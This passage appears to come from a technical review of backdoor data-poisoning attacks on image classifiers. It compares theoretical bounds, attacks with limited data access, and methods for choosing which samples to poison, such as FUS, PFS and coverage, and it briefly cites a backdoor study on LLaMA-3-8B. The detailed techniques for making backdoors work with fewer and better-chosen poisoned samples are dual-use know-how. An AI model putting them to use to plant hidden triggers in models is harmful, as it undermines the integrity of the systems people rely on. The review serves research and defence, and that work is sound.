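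If clean data are always zero in some direction, the attacker can set $\tau$ to zero by choosing that direction. The required length is then $1/\sqrt{C}$, regardless of dataset size. For linear models, Peinemann and colleagues also proved that the poisoned and unpoisoned models then make identical predictions on clean data. The poisoned sample determines the weights in the unused direction, and the clean samples determine all the others. To check this, they added an input feature that was always zero in clean data and found no difference between the two models' predictions on 100 test samples.

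The theorem for neural networks needs stronger conditions. It covers networks of *ReLU* units, which replace negative values with zero, and excludes the constant offsets that most networks include. The layers must be very wide, and the weights must stay close to their random starting values during training. For the trigger to work at test time, the attacker must also know how quickly the network's output can change near the poisoned sample. Peinemann and colleagues consider the result most relevant to lazy training, where Seddik and Seddik found that triggers have to be stronger. The theorems do not conflict, because a single sample can succeed in lazy training if it is long enough.

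Clean performance is easier to guarantee. For one poisoned sample among $n$, the bound is

$$r_{\text{clean}}\le\frac{n}{n-1}\,r_{\text{poisoned}}.$$

This bound is the mixture model's clean-data inequality with $\rho=1/n$. The overlap term disappears because the poison occupies a single point that clean data practically never reach. With 50,000 samples, the factor in the bound is 1.00002.

The attack needed far less strength in experiments than in the proofs. Peinemann and colleagues tested it on seven datasets, including MNIST digits divided into odd and even and CIFAR-10 images divided into vehicles and animals. In the classification tasks, one poisoned sample made the trigger work on every test input. Clean performance changed little, though it dropped modestly in some cases. Measured as a vector, the poisoned CIFAR-10 sample was no longer than the longest clean image. But the trigger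 vector added at test time was about four times as long as that image, so this result does not show that one poisoned photograph can plant a faint trigger. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether defences would detect the poisoned sample or the altered inputs.

Peinemann and colleagues also criticise the definition of success used by Wang and colleagues, who count an attack as successful if its risk stays within some constant multiple of an unpoisoned classifier's risk as the dataset grows. That constant can be very large, so an attack can meet the definition and still fail often on a dataset of realistic size. The one-poison theorem avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for a particular $n$.

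### A race between triggers and features

Unlike the previous models, *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) describes step by step how a small two-layer convolutional network learns a trigger. In their model, an image consists of separate patches. One patch contains one of $K$ useful features, each equally common, and the others contain noise. The attacker replaces a noise patch with the trigger and gives the image the target label.

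The network learns each feature from the roughly $n/K$ images that contain it, and learns the trigger from the $P$ poisoned images. $P$ should therefore be compared with $n/K$, not with the size of the whole dataset. With 10,000 images and 100 features, $n/K$ is 100 images per feature. The network also learns a stronger trigger faster, so a stronger trigger can make up for fewer poisoned images.

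Li and Liu proved that the network learns both the trigger and the ordinary features if

$$P\,\lVert v\rVert^{2}\gg\frac{n}{K},$$

where $\lVert v\rVert$ is the length of the trigger and each feature has length 1. The poisoned images must also be a vanishingly small part of the dataset. The reason is that false labels work against the ordinary features. At the start of training, correctly labelled images strengthen a feature in proportion to $1-\rho$, and mislabelled ones weaken it in proportion to $\rho$, leaving a net effect of about $1-2\rho$. At a 1% poisoning rate, this slows learning by 2%, and the network can still reach high clean accuracy. At 50%, the two effects cancel.

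The conditions are far from those of real image classifiers. For example, the number of training images must be much smaller than the square root of the number of values in a patch, so with 10,000 images, each patch would need well over 100 million values.

For a fixed trigger and a fixed number of features, the theorem's condition requires the poison count to grow at least in proportion to the dataset. Li and Liu also ran experiments on MNIST with a BadNets trigger, and the results do not follow that pattern. They varied the poisoning rate in training sets of different sizes. Converting the rates to counts gives these ASRs, with dashes for combinations they did not test:

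| Training images | 80 poisoned | 100 poisoned | 120 poisoned | 160 poisoned | 200 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.78% | 0.78% | 1.12% | 3.03% | 68.95% |
| 4,000 | 1.01% | – | 85.76% | 96.30% | 99.22% |
| 6,000 | – | – | 84.30% | – | – |
| 8,000 | 6.95% | – | – | 98.88% | – |
| 10,000 | – | 79.15% | – | – | 99.33% |

With 4,000 or more training images, the ASR depends mainly on the number of poisoned images. The ASR is below 10% with 80 poisoned images, around 80% to 86% with 100 to 120, and above 96% with 160 or more. With 200 poisoned images, it is nearly the same for 4,000 training images as for 10,000, although the poisoning rate falls from 5% to 2%. Li and Liu take the falling rate as support for their condition on the poison count. However, a condition that required the count to grow with the dataset would keep the necessary rate constant or raise it. The theorem can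 still be correct, because its condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The smallest dataset is even clearer evidence against simple dilution. With 2,000 training images, 160 poisoned ones achieved an ASR of only 3%, though they made up 8% of the data. One possible reason is that the network trained on this dataset also had the shortest training, if every network made the same number of passes through its data. The table therefore supports a near-constant poison count over a modest range of dataset sizes, but it does not separate the effect of clean data from that of longer training.

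## When the attacker can see only part of the clean data

The amount of clean training data affects what the victim's network learns, but the attacker may have seen only part of that data. Every attack involves three numbers that are easy to confuse: how many clean images the victim trains on, how many clean images the attacker can inspect, and how many images the attacker poisons. The poisoning rate doesn't measure how much the attacker could inspect. In *Diversity Matters* (2026), for example, the attacker poisons only a limited share of the images but has access to the whole released training set when choosing them.

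Someone who publishes an entire dataset has seen all of it. Many developers, however, combine a private collection with pictures from several websites or suppliers, and each supplier sees only its own contribution. If the combined training set were CIFAR-10, different attackers could inspect the following:

| Attacker's position | Clean images the attacker can inspect | Target-class images among them |
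|---|---|---|
| Publishes the whole dataset | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Supplies 2% of it, all classes mixed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Supplies only the target class | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Supplies pictures from elsewhere | 0 | 0 |

All four could poison 100 images, and the victim would train on about 50,000 clean ones in each case.

An attacker can use clean images to carry the trigger, choose which ones to poison, and train a stand-in for the victim's network on which to optimise a trigger. A fixed patch needs only images to carry it, so limited access to clean data matters less for a patch than for an optimised trigger.

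### Fewer images, classes or domains

Sun, Li and colleagues defined this problem in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023; conference version Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and called such attacks *data-constrained*. In a *number-constrained* attack, the malicious source has the same mix of images as the rest of the training set, but fewer of them. In a *class-constrained* attack, the source has only some of the classes. If it has only the target class, the attack is clean-label, and if it has only one other class, the attacker has to change the labels. In a *domain-constrained* attack, the source has a different kind of image, such as large photographs of cars when the other sources supply tiny ones. In the extreme case, none of its images are of the kind the victim will use the network on.

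Sun and colleagues first tested three existing triggers on CIFAR-10 with a standard convolutional network, and averaged five runs. The triggers were a BadNets patch of two by two pixels, a second picture blended in at 15% opacity, and a *universal adversarial perturbation*, which is a single faint pattern optimised to push a trained network towards the target class on almost any image. The ASR fell as the number of poisoned images shrank, and also when 1,000 poisoned images (2% of the training set) came from fewer classes. In the domain test, the attacker replaced CIFAR-10 pictures with ImageNet pictures, and the ASR on CIFAR-10 test images fell as the replaced share grew. This test used 1,000 poisoned images for the patch and the blended picture, and 500 (1%) for the optimised pattern.

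The number-constrained experiment varied the poison count, not the number of clean images the attacker could inspect. For a patch or a blended picture, seeing more clean images would help mainly by providing more images to poison, so the experiment gives the usual curve of ASR against poison count. The optimised pattern depends on what the attacker can see, but Sun and colleagues built it with a network trained on the entire training set, which they acknowledge a real attacker in this position would not have. The pattern worked relatively well with few poisoned images, but this doesn't show how well it would work if the attacker could see only a few clean images.

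The class-constrained experiment is more informative because the poison count stayed at 1,000. The ASR was highest when the poisoned images came from all classes, lower when they came from one class other than the target, and lowest when they came from the target class with correct labels.

In a test on aerial photographs, backdoors were less successful when the attacker could poison only one class. Sun and colleagues trained on 1,050 images from the UCM dataset, which shows 21 kinds of land use, and poisoned 5% of them, or about 52 images. When the poisoned images came from all classes, the patch had an ASR of 91.6% and the blended picture 79.8%. When the same number came from a single class other than the target, the ASRs were 69.2% and 32.9%. The single-class attacker still needed access to much of that class, since a class has only about 50 training images on average.

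The domain restriction lowered the ASR less than the class restriction did. On CIFAR-10, at a 2% poisoning rate, an attacker who used only pictures from outside the training set had a higher ASR than one who used training images from a single non-target class. Sun and colleagues conclude that the variety of the poisoned images also matters. Keeping the training set secret is therefore weak protection against an attacker who can supply varied, mislabelled pictures from elsewhere.

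### Does the network learn the trigger together with the picture?

Sun and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to *entanglement*, meaning that the network uses the content of a poisoned image as well as the trigger to predict the target label. Suppose every poisoned image is a truck with a patch and the label "bird". The network could learn that anything with the patch is a bird, or only that a truck with the patch is a bird. If it partly learns the second rule, a patched cat has only some of the features it associates with "bird". If the poisoned images come from every class, no particular content goes with the patch, so the network is more likely to rely on the patch alone. With clean-label poison, the ordinary features of the target class also compete with the trigger.

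Sun and colleagues offer three observations as evidence. The first is that the patch and the blended picture did about equally well without restrictions, but the patch did much better with them. They argue that the network entangles a blended photograph more because it resembles ordinary image content more than a tiny patch does. But equal success at a large budget does not show that two triggers are equally strong, because the ASR levels off near 100%. A restriction that weakens both could reveal an existing difference even without entanglement. On the aerial photographs, the patch was already 12 points ahead when the poison came from all classes.

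Their second observation is that, with 1,000 poisoned images, images from all classes worked better than images from one non-target class, and images from the target class worked worst. Entanglement predicts this order, but so does variety, because images from ten classes differ more from each other than images from one. Variety is the more important part of the explanation, because outside pictures worked better than a single class of real CIFAR-10 images, even though they differed in kind from the test images. Entanglement can explain this only if a wide mix of content stops the network from linking any particular content to the trigger.

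The third observation comes from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that most influence a network's answer. In a CIFAR-100 network with a BadNets backdoor, the highlighted regions differed greatly between images with the same patch. If the network relied on the patch alone, Grad-CAM should have highlighted the patch every time, so the image's content probably matters too. But the maps are approximate, and they do not show that content caused the failures under restricted access. Comparing a network poisoned from one class with one poisoned from all classes would give better evidence.

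A more direct test would poison only trucks and measure the ASR separately for each class of test image. If entanglement is the cause, the trigger should work more often on trucks than on cats. If it worked equally often on both, the weakness of single-class poison would need another explanation. The three observations make it likely that the content of poisoned images affects the backdoor, but they do not separate the effect of mismatched content from that of too little variety.

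### A public model in place of the missing images

An attacker who cannot train a stand-in network on the victim's data can use a public one instead. Sun and colleagues used CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a caption, so it can sort pictures into classes from the class names alone. The attacker therefore needs the class names but no pictures from the other suppliers.

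Sun and colleagues used CLIP to optimise triggers that stand out from ordinary image content or push images towards the target class. They also used it to erase content, by adding faint noise to each poisoned image until CLIP could no longer classify it correctly. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 50-class part of ImageNet, the optimised triggers usually had a higher ASR than the patch and the blended picture, and erasing content usually raised it further. The extra computing took less than eight minutes for 2,000 images on one data-centre processor.

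CLIP was trained mostly on everyday pictures, which look different from aerial photographs. On the UCM dataset, Sun and colleagues compared CLIP with a version that other researchers had trained further on satellite images. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. In the single-class columns, the poisoned samples come from one class other than the target.

| Trigger | Public model | Content erased | ASR, poison from all classes | ASR, poison from one class |
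|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | None | No | 91.6% | 69.2% |
| Patch | CLIP | Yes | 92.1% | 66.1% |
| Patch | Satellite version | Yes | 95.2% | 83.7% |
| Blended picture | None | No | 79.8% | 32.9% |
| Blended picture | CLIP | Yes | 80.5% | 33.8% |
| Blended picture | Satellite version | Yes | 90.4% | 52.6% |
| Optimised towards target | CLIP | No | 86.0% | 72.2% |
| Optimised towards target | CLIP | Yes | 96.2% | 71.9% |
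| Optimised towards target | Satellite version | Yes | 99.0% | 86.5% |

Erasing content with ordinary CLIP hardly helped the patch or the blended picture here, and with single-class poison the patch did slightly worse. The satellite version of CLIP helped in every case. Unusual images therefore give some protection, but only until someone publishes a model for them. Sun and colleagues suggest using a medical version of CLIP for medical images.

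The table also shows that erasing content strengthens the backdoor but does not consistently help more when the attacker's access is restricted, as it should if entanglement with content is what holds back single-class poison. With the satellite version, erasing raised the patch's ASR by 14.5 points for single-class poison and 3.6 points for poison from all classes, but the all-class attack had much less room to improve. As a share of the test images on which the trigger had failed, erasing removed 47% of the patch's failures in the single-class case and 43% in the all-class case. For the blended picture, it removed 29% and 52%, respectively.

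Public models helped least with clean-label attacks, where Sun and colleagues report limited gains at low poisoning rates. Raising the limit on pixel changes from 8 to 16 improved the ASR in these attacks by more than 500%, but made the changes easier to notice. The ASR must therefore have been below 17% before.

Triggers that push images towards the target class exploit weaknesses that networks have even without poisoning, so part of their success may be baseline ASR rather than the effect of a backdoor.

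Replacing the missing data did not noticeably change clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy for each of the three network types varied by at most 0.4 percentage points across all triggers and restrictions, with and without erased content, and all results fell between 91.9% and 93.0%. On the ImageNet classes, accuracy for the two types tested varied by at most 0.8 and 1.0 points. The CLIP-based methods lowered accuracy no more than the older triggers did, but without an unpoisoned network for comparison, these results don't show whether poisoning itself lowered it.

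### A supplier with a single class

*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who supplies all the training data for the target class and sees no other training data. This could happen when each supplier photographs the plants of one region, or when users of a face-recognition system send in pictures of themselves. The attacker also knows nothing about the victim's network or how it is trained.

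Attackers usually find the most useful images to poison by training a network on all the classes, which this attacker cannot do. Nguyen and colleagues instead used either a public pretrained network or one they trained to tell the target class from unrelated pictures. They used these networks only to select unusual images within the target class, and left the triggers unchanged. The table gives the ASR when they poisoned 10% of the target class in CIFAR-10 and in GTSRB, the dataset of German traffic signs. SIG is the faint wave pattern.

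| How the attacker chose the images | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, SIG | Traffic signs, patch | Traffic signs, SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 45.0% | 60.5% | 5.8% | 48.1% |
| Public network trained without labels | 91.7% | 80.6% | 10.9% | 57.1% |
| Public network trained with labels | 92.1% | 85.4% | 8.5% | 56.1% |
| Own network, unrelated pictures as one class | 80.8% | 79.1% | 6.2% | 51.7% |
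| Own network, unrelated pictures in 200 classes | 81.3% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 47.6% |

On CIFAR-10, using a public network compensated for much of the clean data the attacker could not see. The patch succeeded more often with 250 images chosen using such a network (90.0%) than with 1,000 chosen at random (78.3%). The public networks were trained on photographs of objects and animals, much like those in CIFAR-10, and they helped far less on traffic signs.

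Nguyen and colleagues report consistent improvements on traffic signs, but training on unrelated pictures in 200 classes sometimes made the attack worse than random choice. With the blended trigger and a different victim network, for instance, it lowered the ASR from 26.4% to 20.2%. The change of subject may not be the only reason for the weaker results. A tenth of the target class was 1% of the training set for CIFAR-10 but 0.38% for the traffic signs, where random poisoning with the patch had also failed.

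Clean accuracy again changed little. With the SIG trigger on CIFAR-10, one victim network was about 94.6% accurate on clean images when the attacker poisoned random images, and less than half a percentage point lower when the attacker chose which images to poison.

A supplier of a single class has far more control over the target class than someone who supplies a small part of every class. The mixed supplier in the first table could poison at most 100 correctly labelled images of the target class (2%), while the single-class supplier could poison all 5,000. A victim who assigns each class to a different supplier therefore hides most of the data from each supplier, but also allows the one who supplies the target class to poison any share of it.

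### Attacks with even less data

In more recent work, attackers need fewer of the victim's images, or none. Yang and colleagues designed their checkerboard without any images and needed images of the target class only to add it to them. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) give the attacker a small dataset and a pretrained network to use in optimising a trigger. In the easiest setting, the dataset and network match the victim's. In the hardest, the attacker knows neither the victim's data nor the victim's network and relies on public or synthetic images.

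Feng and colleagues report an ASR of at least 90% at poisoning rates of 0.01% or less, with a loss of clean accuracy below 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.01% would be five images. They call the attack data-free, which can only mean that it uses none of the victim's data, because the attacker still uses a dataset to optimise the trigger. The trigger moves an image's internal features towards those of the target class, so here too the baseline ASR is needed to tell how much of the success comes from the poison.

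Access to the victim's network can also replace access to its data. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) considers *active learning*, in which a network selects the unlabelled images most useful for its training and people then label them. The attacker has never seen the original training data but can use the current network and alter some of the incoming images. The labels stay correct because people assign them after the alteration. A poisoned image enters the training set only if the network selects it, so the number of images the attacker alters is only an upper limit on the poison count.

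In *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), the attacker alters a diffusion model, a program that generates images from text, so that its pictures of the target class contain a hidden trigger. The victim generates pictures with this model and adds them to the training data, so the attacker supplies no images directly. The pictures still match the text requests, so their labels are correct. The victim sets the poison count by choosing how many of these pictures to generate.

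Limited access to clean data therefore protects less than it did against the attacks Sun and colleagues tested first. It mainly hampers attackers who need a stand-in network, and a public model can often serve as one if the victim's images are of a common kind. Limits on what the attacker can contribute are more reliable. An attacker who has few images, has images from only one class or cannot control the labels faces a harder task, and a public model removes only part of the difficulty.

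The victim also has more information than any one supplier. *SCR* (2026), a paper on detecting poison from a malicious contributor, assumes a defender who can examine the full training set and control training, but does not know whether any of the data is poisoned or which class the poison targets. This defender also has a small set of labelled images known to be clean. Such a set is hardest to obtain when one supplier provides all the images of a class, as in the cases Nguyen and colleagues describe, because the victim may have no other source for that class.

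## Why some poisoned images count for more than others

Attackers with the same trigger, data access and poison count can get very different results depending on which examples they poison. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) changes only this choice in three backdoor settings for the language model LLaMA-3-8B, and the ASR ranged from 3% to 80%. A defender who tests only randomly chosen examples can therefore badly underestimate what a careful attacker could do with the same budget.

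Reported differences between image classifiers are smaller but in the same direction. Most experiments on poisoning budgets pick the images at random, so their counts are closer to what a careless attacker needs than to the minimum.

### Images that the network keeps forgetting

Xia, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, borrowed a measure from research on ordinary training. A *forgetting event* happens when the network classifies a training image correctly at one point in training and wrongly at the next. For a poisoned image, "correctly" means as the target class $t$. If $f_s$ is the network after pass $s$ through the data and $E$ is the number of passes, the number of forgetting events for a poisoned image $x'$ is

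$$F(x')=\#\{\,s<E:\ f_s(x')=t\ \text{and}\ f_{s+1}(x')\neq t\,\}.$$

Xia and colleagues added 2,500 poisoned images to CIFAR-10, with a second picture blended faintly into each as the trigger. The network never forgot 66.1% of them, forgot 17.0% once and forgot 16.9% at least twice. They then removed poisoned images step by step. Random removal lowered the ASR from the start. When they removed the least forgotten images first, the ASR hardly changed until 40% were gone, fell slightly between 40% and 60%, and fell quickly after that. The network had never forgotten any of the first 60% removed, so the slight drop shows that even never-forgotten images contributed to the attack.

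Poisoning many images in a single trial run and keeping those the network forgets most often works poorly. With more poison, the network learns the trigger so easily that the number of images it forgets more than once stays about the same. The *Filtering-and-Updating Strategy* (FUS) instead keeps the trial pool as small as the final budget. After each trial run, it replaces the least forgotten images in the pool with randomly drawn ones. By default, it replaces half the pool and repeats this ten times.

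Xia and colleagues also varied the share that FUS replaces. Replacing the whole pool every time amounts to random choice, which gives a comparison at equal poison counts:

| Poison count | ASR, whole pool replaced (random choice) | ASR, 30% of pool replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 87.6% | 92.3% |
| 750 | 93.2% | 96.6% |
| 1,000 | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| 1,500 | 96.3% | 98.8% |

The 750 selected images did slightly better than 1,500 random ones. In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, FUS needed 25% to 53% fewer poisoned images than random selection to reach the same attack success rate. The comparison was fair to random selection, which got 30 attempts for every three by FUS, and only the best attempt counted for each method. When the victim's network or training settings differed from those in the trial runs, FUS needed 14% to 59% fewer images.

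FUS tends to pick images from classes that resemble the target, such as cars when the target is "truck". This class mix does not seem to explain its success, and Xia and colleagues call it "a symptom, not a cause". Random images with the same mix did about as well as an even random choice (95.8% against 95.7% for trucks).

### Similarity helps only with variety

The successor to FUS offers an explanation. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, looked at the *loss* $L$, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and at how its slope changes when the trigger $k$ is added to an image $x$:

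$$\gamma(x)=\bigl\lVert \nabla_x L(x+k)-\nabla_x L(x)\bigr\rVert .$$

A low value of a measure called curvature suggests that the boundary between an image and its poisoned version is smooth. The images chosen by FUS had lower curvature than randomly chosen ones.

The 500 images with the lowest curvature made a better poison set than the 500 with the highest, but both sets did worse than 500 random images. Choosing 500 at random from the 5,000 images with the lowest curvature worked better than either fully random choice or FUS. Li and colleagues conclude that the most extreme images are too alike. Their improved method, FUS++, therefore starts with a large pool of low-curvature images and searches it for those that the network forgets.

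FUS++ reduced the number of poisoned images needed by 50% to 65% when the attacker's trial runs matched the victim's training, and by about 20% to 60% when they didn't. Its main advantage over FUS is speed, since it needed two rounds of trial training instead of 15. Across 16 combinations of network and training settings on CIFAR-10, the average ASR with 500 poisoned images was 92.3% for both methods and 87.1% for random choice. Clean accuracy was 92.2% with FUS++ and 92.1% with randomly chosen images.

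An image's value also depends on the trigger. Li and colleagues selected images using one trigger and then attacked with another. Images selected with a Hello Kitty picture still worked well, but those selected with a rainbow-coloured tube did not. A defender therefore cannot rely on a fixed list of dangerous images to check.

Another method reaches a similar result without trial attacks. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency*, measure how similar an image and its poisoned version look to a network $g$ trained on clean data:

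$$\text{similarity}(x)=\frac{g(x)\cdot g(T(x))}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(T(x))\rVert}.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of features the network computes for the image $x$. In a dirty-label attack, the clean and poisoned versions of an image have different labels. If their features are nearly the same, the network has to use the trigger to tell them apart. This argument is strongest when the clean original stays in the training set.

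The 500 most similar images again did worse than 500 random ones, so the method, PFS, first selects ten times as many similar images as it needs and then picks from them at random. Li and colleagues argue from theory that poisoned images work better when they are close both to their clean originals and to the triggered test images. Their argument relies on images being uniformly distributed, which photographs are not, so the experiments are better evidence.

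Those experiments also show that FUS can fall behind PFS when the victim's network differs from the one used in FUS's trial attacks. The trial attacks used the VGG16 network design and one fixed set of image distortions, such as random cropping. Li and colleagues varied the distortions in the victim's training and averaged the ASR for 500 images with the blended trigger. When the victim also used VGG16, FUS reached 87.2%, PFS 85.6% and random choice 79.8%. When the victim used ResNet18, PFS reached 90.6%, FUS 89.1% and random choice 82.4%. Combining PFS and FUS gave the highest averages on both networks.

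### Odd images in clean-label attacks

In Nguyen and colleagues' clean-label attack, the attacker supplies only images of the target class, and the attack works better when the most unusual of these are poisoned. If the class is birds, for example, a typical bird's features help the network learn the label and so compete with the trigger. The features of an unusual bird help less, which makes the network more likely to rely on the trigger. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* gives the same explanation for earlier methods that ranked images by forgetting events, loss or the size of the training signal.

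To test the idea, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on all the classes and ranked the target-class images by how badly it predicted their labels, with the worst-predicted images counted as the hardest. They used the faint wave trigger, SIG, and poisoned 10% of the class each time. ASR was higher when the poisoned images were harder. Their attacker cannot train such a network, so they also scored each image by its average distance from its 50 nearest neighbours in the target class, using features from a public network. This score correlated with the first ranking at 0.50, and ASR again rose from easy images to hard ones.

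The saving can be large. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 as the victim, 250 selected images outperformed 1,000 random ones for all three triggers:

| Trigger | 250 random images | 250 selected images | 1,000 random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 30.8% | 90.0% | 78.3% |
| Blended picture | 28.9% | 47.7% | 44.3% |
| SIG | 50.3% | 81.7% | 78.5% |

On another network, VGG19, the fourfold saving held only for the patch. With SIG, 250 images chosen by the best selection method reached 57.2% backdoor success, compared with 22.3% for 250 random images and 67.6% for 1,000 random images.

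Only the VGG19 results hint that selection might lower clean accuracy. With 1,000 poisoned images, accuracy was 93.0% for random choice and between 91.3% and 91.8% for the selection methods. But random choice gave only about 91.9% at the two smaller budgets, so the 93.0% may be an outlier.

### Covering the whole range of images

*Diversity Matters* takes a different approach for dirty-label attacks with very small budgets. Methods that score images one at a time can choose several near-duplicates, which matters little among 500 images but wastes much of a budget of 20. The paper's method divides the possible images into as many groups as the attacker can poison, using features from a public network, and takes the most typical image in each. The aim is a low *coverage error*, the average squared distance from a candidate to the nearest chosen image:

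$$\Delta(S)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\ \min_{s\in S}\lVert h_i-h_s\rVert^2 .$$

$C$ is the set of candidates, $S$ the set the attacker chooses and $h_i$ the features of image $i$.

The paper compares seven methods at equal budgets, which for the results below were 20 images on CIFAR-10 and 23 on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. Each ASR is an average over five runs. The last two columns show results for the patch on CIFAR-10 and the time needed to choose images there.

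| How the attacker chose the images | Patch, CIFAR-10 | Blended, CIFAR-10 | Patch, Imagenette | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 81.2% | 87.3% | 68.3% | 94.26% | under 1 s |
| Forgetting events (FUS) | 86.1% | 88.4% | 78.7% | 94.26% | 3,542 s |
| Similarity and random choice (PFS) | 85.7% | 93.7% | 83.4% | 94.23% | 43 s |
| Distance of prediction from target label | 91.1% | 92.8% | 87.4% | 94.16% | 354 s |
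| Amount of fine detail | 84.3% | 88.5% | 84.5% | 94.30% | 2 s |
| Estimated influence on the backdoor | 86.2% | 89.4% | 85.4% | 94.33% | 2,828 s |
| Coverage | 98.3% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 94.53% | 21 s |

Coverage had the highest ASR in every column and in the paper's other three tests, which used a blended trigger on Imagenette and both triggers on Tiny ImageNet. Selection had no visible effect on clean accuracy. All seven patch results on CIFAR-10 were within about 0.2 points of the unpoisoned network's 94.38%.

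Random choice was also less reliable. On Imagenette, its ASR had a standard deviation of 14.7 points between runs, compared with 1.7 for coverage. When the target on CIFAR-10 was "frog", random choice reached an ASR of only about 45%, compared with about 89% for coverage. A defender who tests one target class with one random set of 20 images could easily mistake the effect of that particular set for a property of the network.

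Coverage did 11.0 points better than choosing images at random with the same number from each class, so class mix was again not the main explanation. It also did 7.4 points better than choosing a random image from each of its own groups, so picking the most typical image from each group mattered. This seems to contradict the advice to pick unusual images.

The contrast is sharper with a stricter kind of coverage, which minimises the distance to the worst-covered candidate instead of the average distance. It therefore uses part of the budget on rare, isolated pictures. Its ASR was about 51%, some 30 points below random choice.

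### When to prefer hard images

Choosing hard images helps Nguyen and colleagues' clean-label attack, while choosing isolated ones hurts the dirty-label attack in *Diversity Matters*. Much of this difference comes from the labels. In a clean-label attack, most candidates are easy because their labels fit, so the attacker gains by finding the hard exceptions. In a dirty-label attack, every candidate from another class is already hard because its label is wrong, and the attacker has less to gain from finding the hardest. The trigger must still work on all sorts of test images, and the network is most likely to learn this from similarly varied poisoned images. *Diversity Matters* treats clean-label selection as a separate problem and does not test it.

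Li and colleagues' FUS++ experiments support this explanation. On CIFAR-10, selection raised the ASR by 7 to 17 points in clean-label attacks but by only 3 to 7 points in dirty-label ones. The triggers also differed, so the labels may not fully explain the difference. In the PFS paper, Li and colleagues also note that an earlier outlier method, designed for clean-label attacks on two-class problems, worked less well with false labels and more classes.

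The size of the budget matters as well. A random set of 500 images from nine classes contains about 55 from each, so it already has plenty of variety, and an attacker can afford to filter for difficulty. With 20 images, the chance of missing any particular class is

$$\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{20}\approx 9.5\%,$$

so a random draw leaves out almost one class on average. Forgetting events are also harder to use at this size. With a pool of 20 and the original settings, FUS would try only about 120 of the 45,000 candidates. This may be why it gained just 4.9 points over random choice for the patch and 1.1 for the blended picture.

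The two principles may also overlap. An unusual bird probably looks more like pictures from other classes, and the trigger has to work on those pictures. Choosing unusual members of the target class could therefore be the closest a clean-label attacker can get to covering the test images. An experiment could check this by comparing birds that resemble other classes with equally unusual birds that resemble nothing else in the dataset.

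### One source class or many

Variety also matters when attackers choose which classes to take images from. In *one-to-one* poisoning, all poisoned images come from a single source class, and in *many-to-one* poisoning they come from every class except the target. Truong and colleagues compared the two with the same number of poisoned images, equal to 10% of the target class. Their usual design kept every class at its original size, so neither strategy could benefit from a change in class balance.

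| Dataset and network | ASR, one-to-one | ASR, many-to-one | Clean accuracy, one-to-one | Clean accuracy, many-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, ResNet50 | 54% | 72% | 90% | 88% |
| Flowers, NasNet | 37% | 71% | 85% | 86% |
| Flowers, NasNet-Mobile | 13% | 35% | 81% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 58% | 97% | 71% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10, NasNet | 27% | 73% | 93% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, NasNet-Mobile | 40% | 85% | 85% | 86% |

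Many-to-one poisoning had a much higher ASR in every row, while clean accuracy was sometimes slightly higher and sometimes slightly lower. Truong and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, suggest that spreading the trigger across many classes helps the network learn it. The many-to-one results don't include the spread between runs, but most of the gaps in ASR are far larger than the spread for one-to-one poisoning.

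The scoring method may explain part of the gap. If the test covered all classes except the target, a backdoor that worked only on its own source class would score about 11% on CIFAR-10, even if it worked every time on that class. The one-to-one scores of 27% to 58% are well above that, so these backdoors partly carry over to other classes. A defender who tests the trigger on only one class could miss such a backdoor or overestimate how well it works.

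### Poison in one target class can help another

Each of these attacks has one target class. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) studies a backdoor that can make a model assign an image to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with a different trigger for each. With 2,000 poisoned images, or 0.16% of the training set, each class gets only two.

The triggers succeed because they are related. Each is a small grid of 30 black and white squares that encodes features of its target class, and similar classes have similar grids. Poisoned images for one class therefore also help the network learn the triggers for others. With two poisoned images per class, the related grids had an average ASR of 80.1%, compared with 0.1% for unrelated random grids. ASR for the related grids varied widely by class, with a median of 98% and a minimum of 0%. With eight images per class, the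 random grids reached 100% and the related ones 95.7%, so related triggers help only when there are too few poisoned images for the network to learn each trigger separately.

Schneider and colleagues measured the transfer directly by putting one poisoned image in each of 100 classes and increasing the amount of poison in the other 900. The ASR for the 100 classes rose from negligible to over 70%, although their own poison never changed. The effect did not require poison in most of the classes. With 4,600 poisoned images in all, the ASR for the 100 classes was 72.8% when the rest of the poison was spread over the other 900 classes and 67.7% when it was concentrated in another 100, at about 45 images per class.

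Random grids showed no such transfer. Poison in one class therefore does not make a network generally easier to backdoor, and the attacker has to design the triggers to share features. Each of the 100 classes had one poisoned image, so the experiment does not show whether a class with none would be vulnerable.

Clean accuracy gave no warning. It was 68.5% without poison and between 68.5% and 69.8% with the universal backdoor.

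A limit on the number of poisoned images in each class therefore does not limit the risk to that class. A defender who tolerated one poisoned image in roughly 1,280 would accept all 100 classes in this experiment. An inspector who checked 100 random images from one of these classes would have only an 8% chance of seeing the poisoned one. Protecting a few important classes, such as "stop sign", is also not enough if the attacker can poison less important ones.

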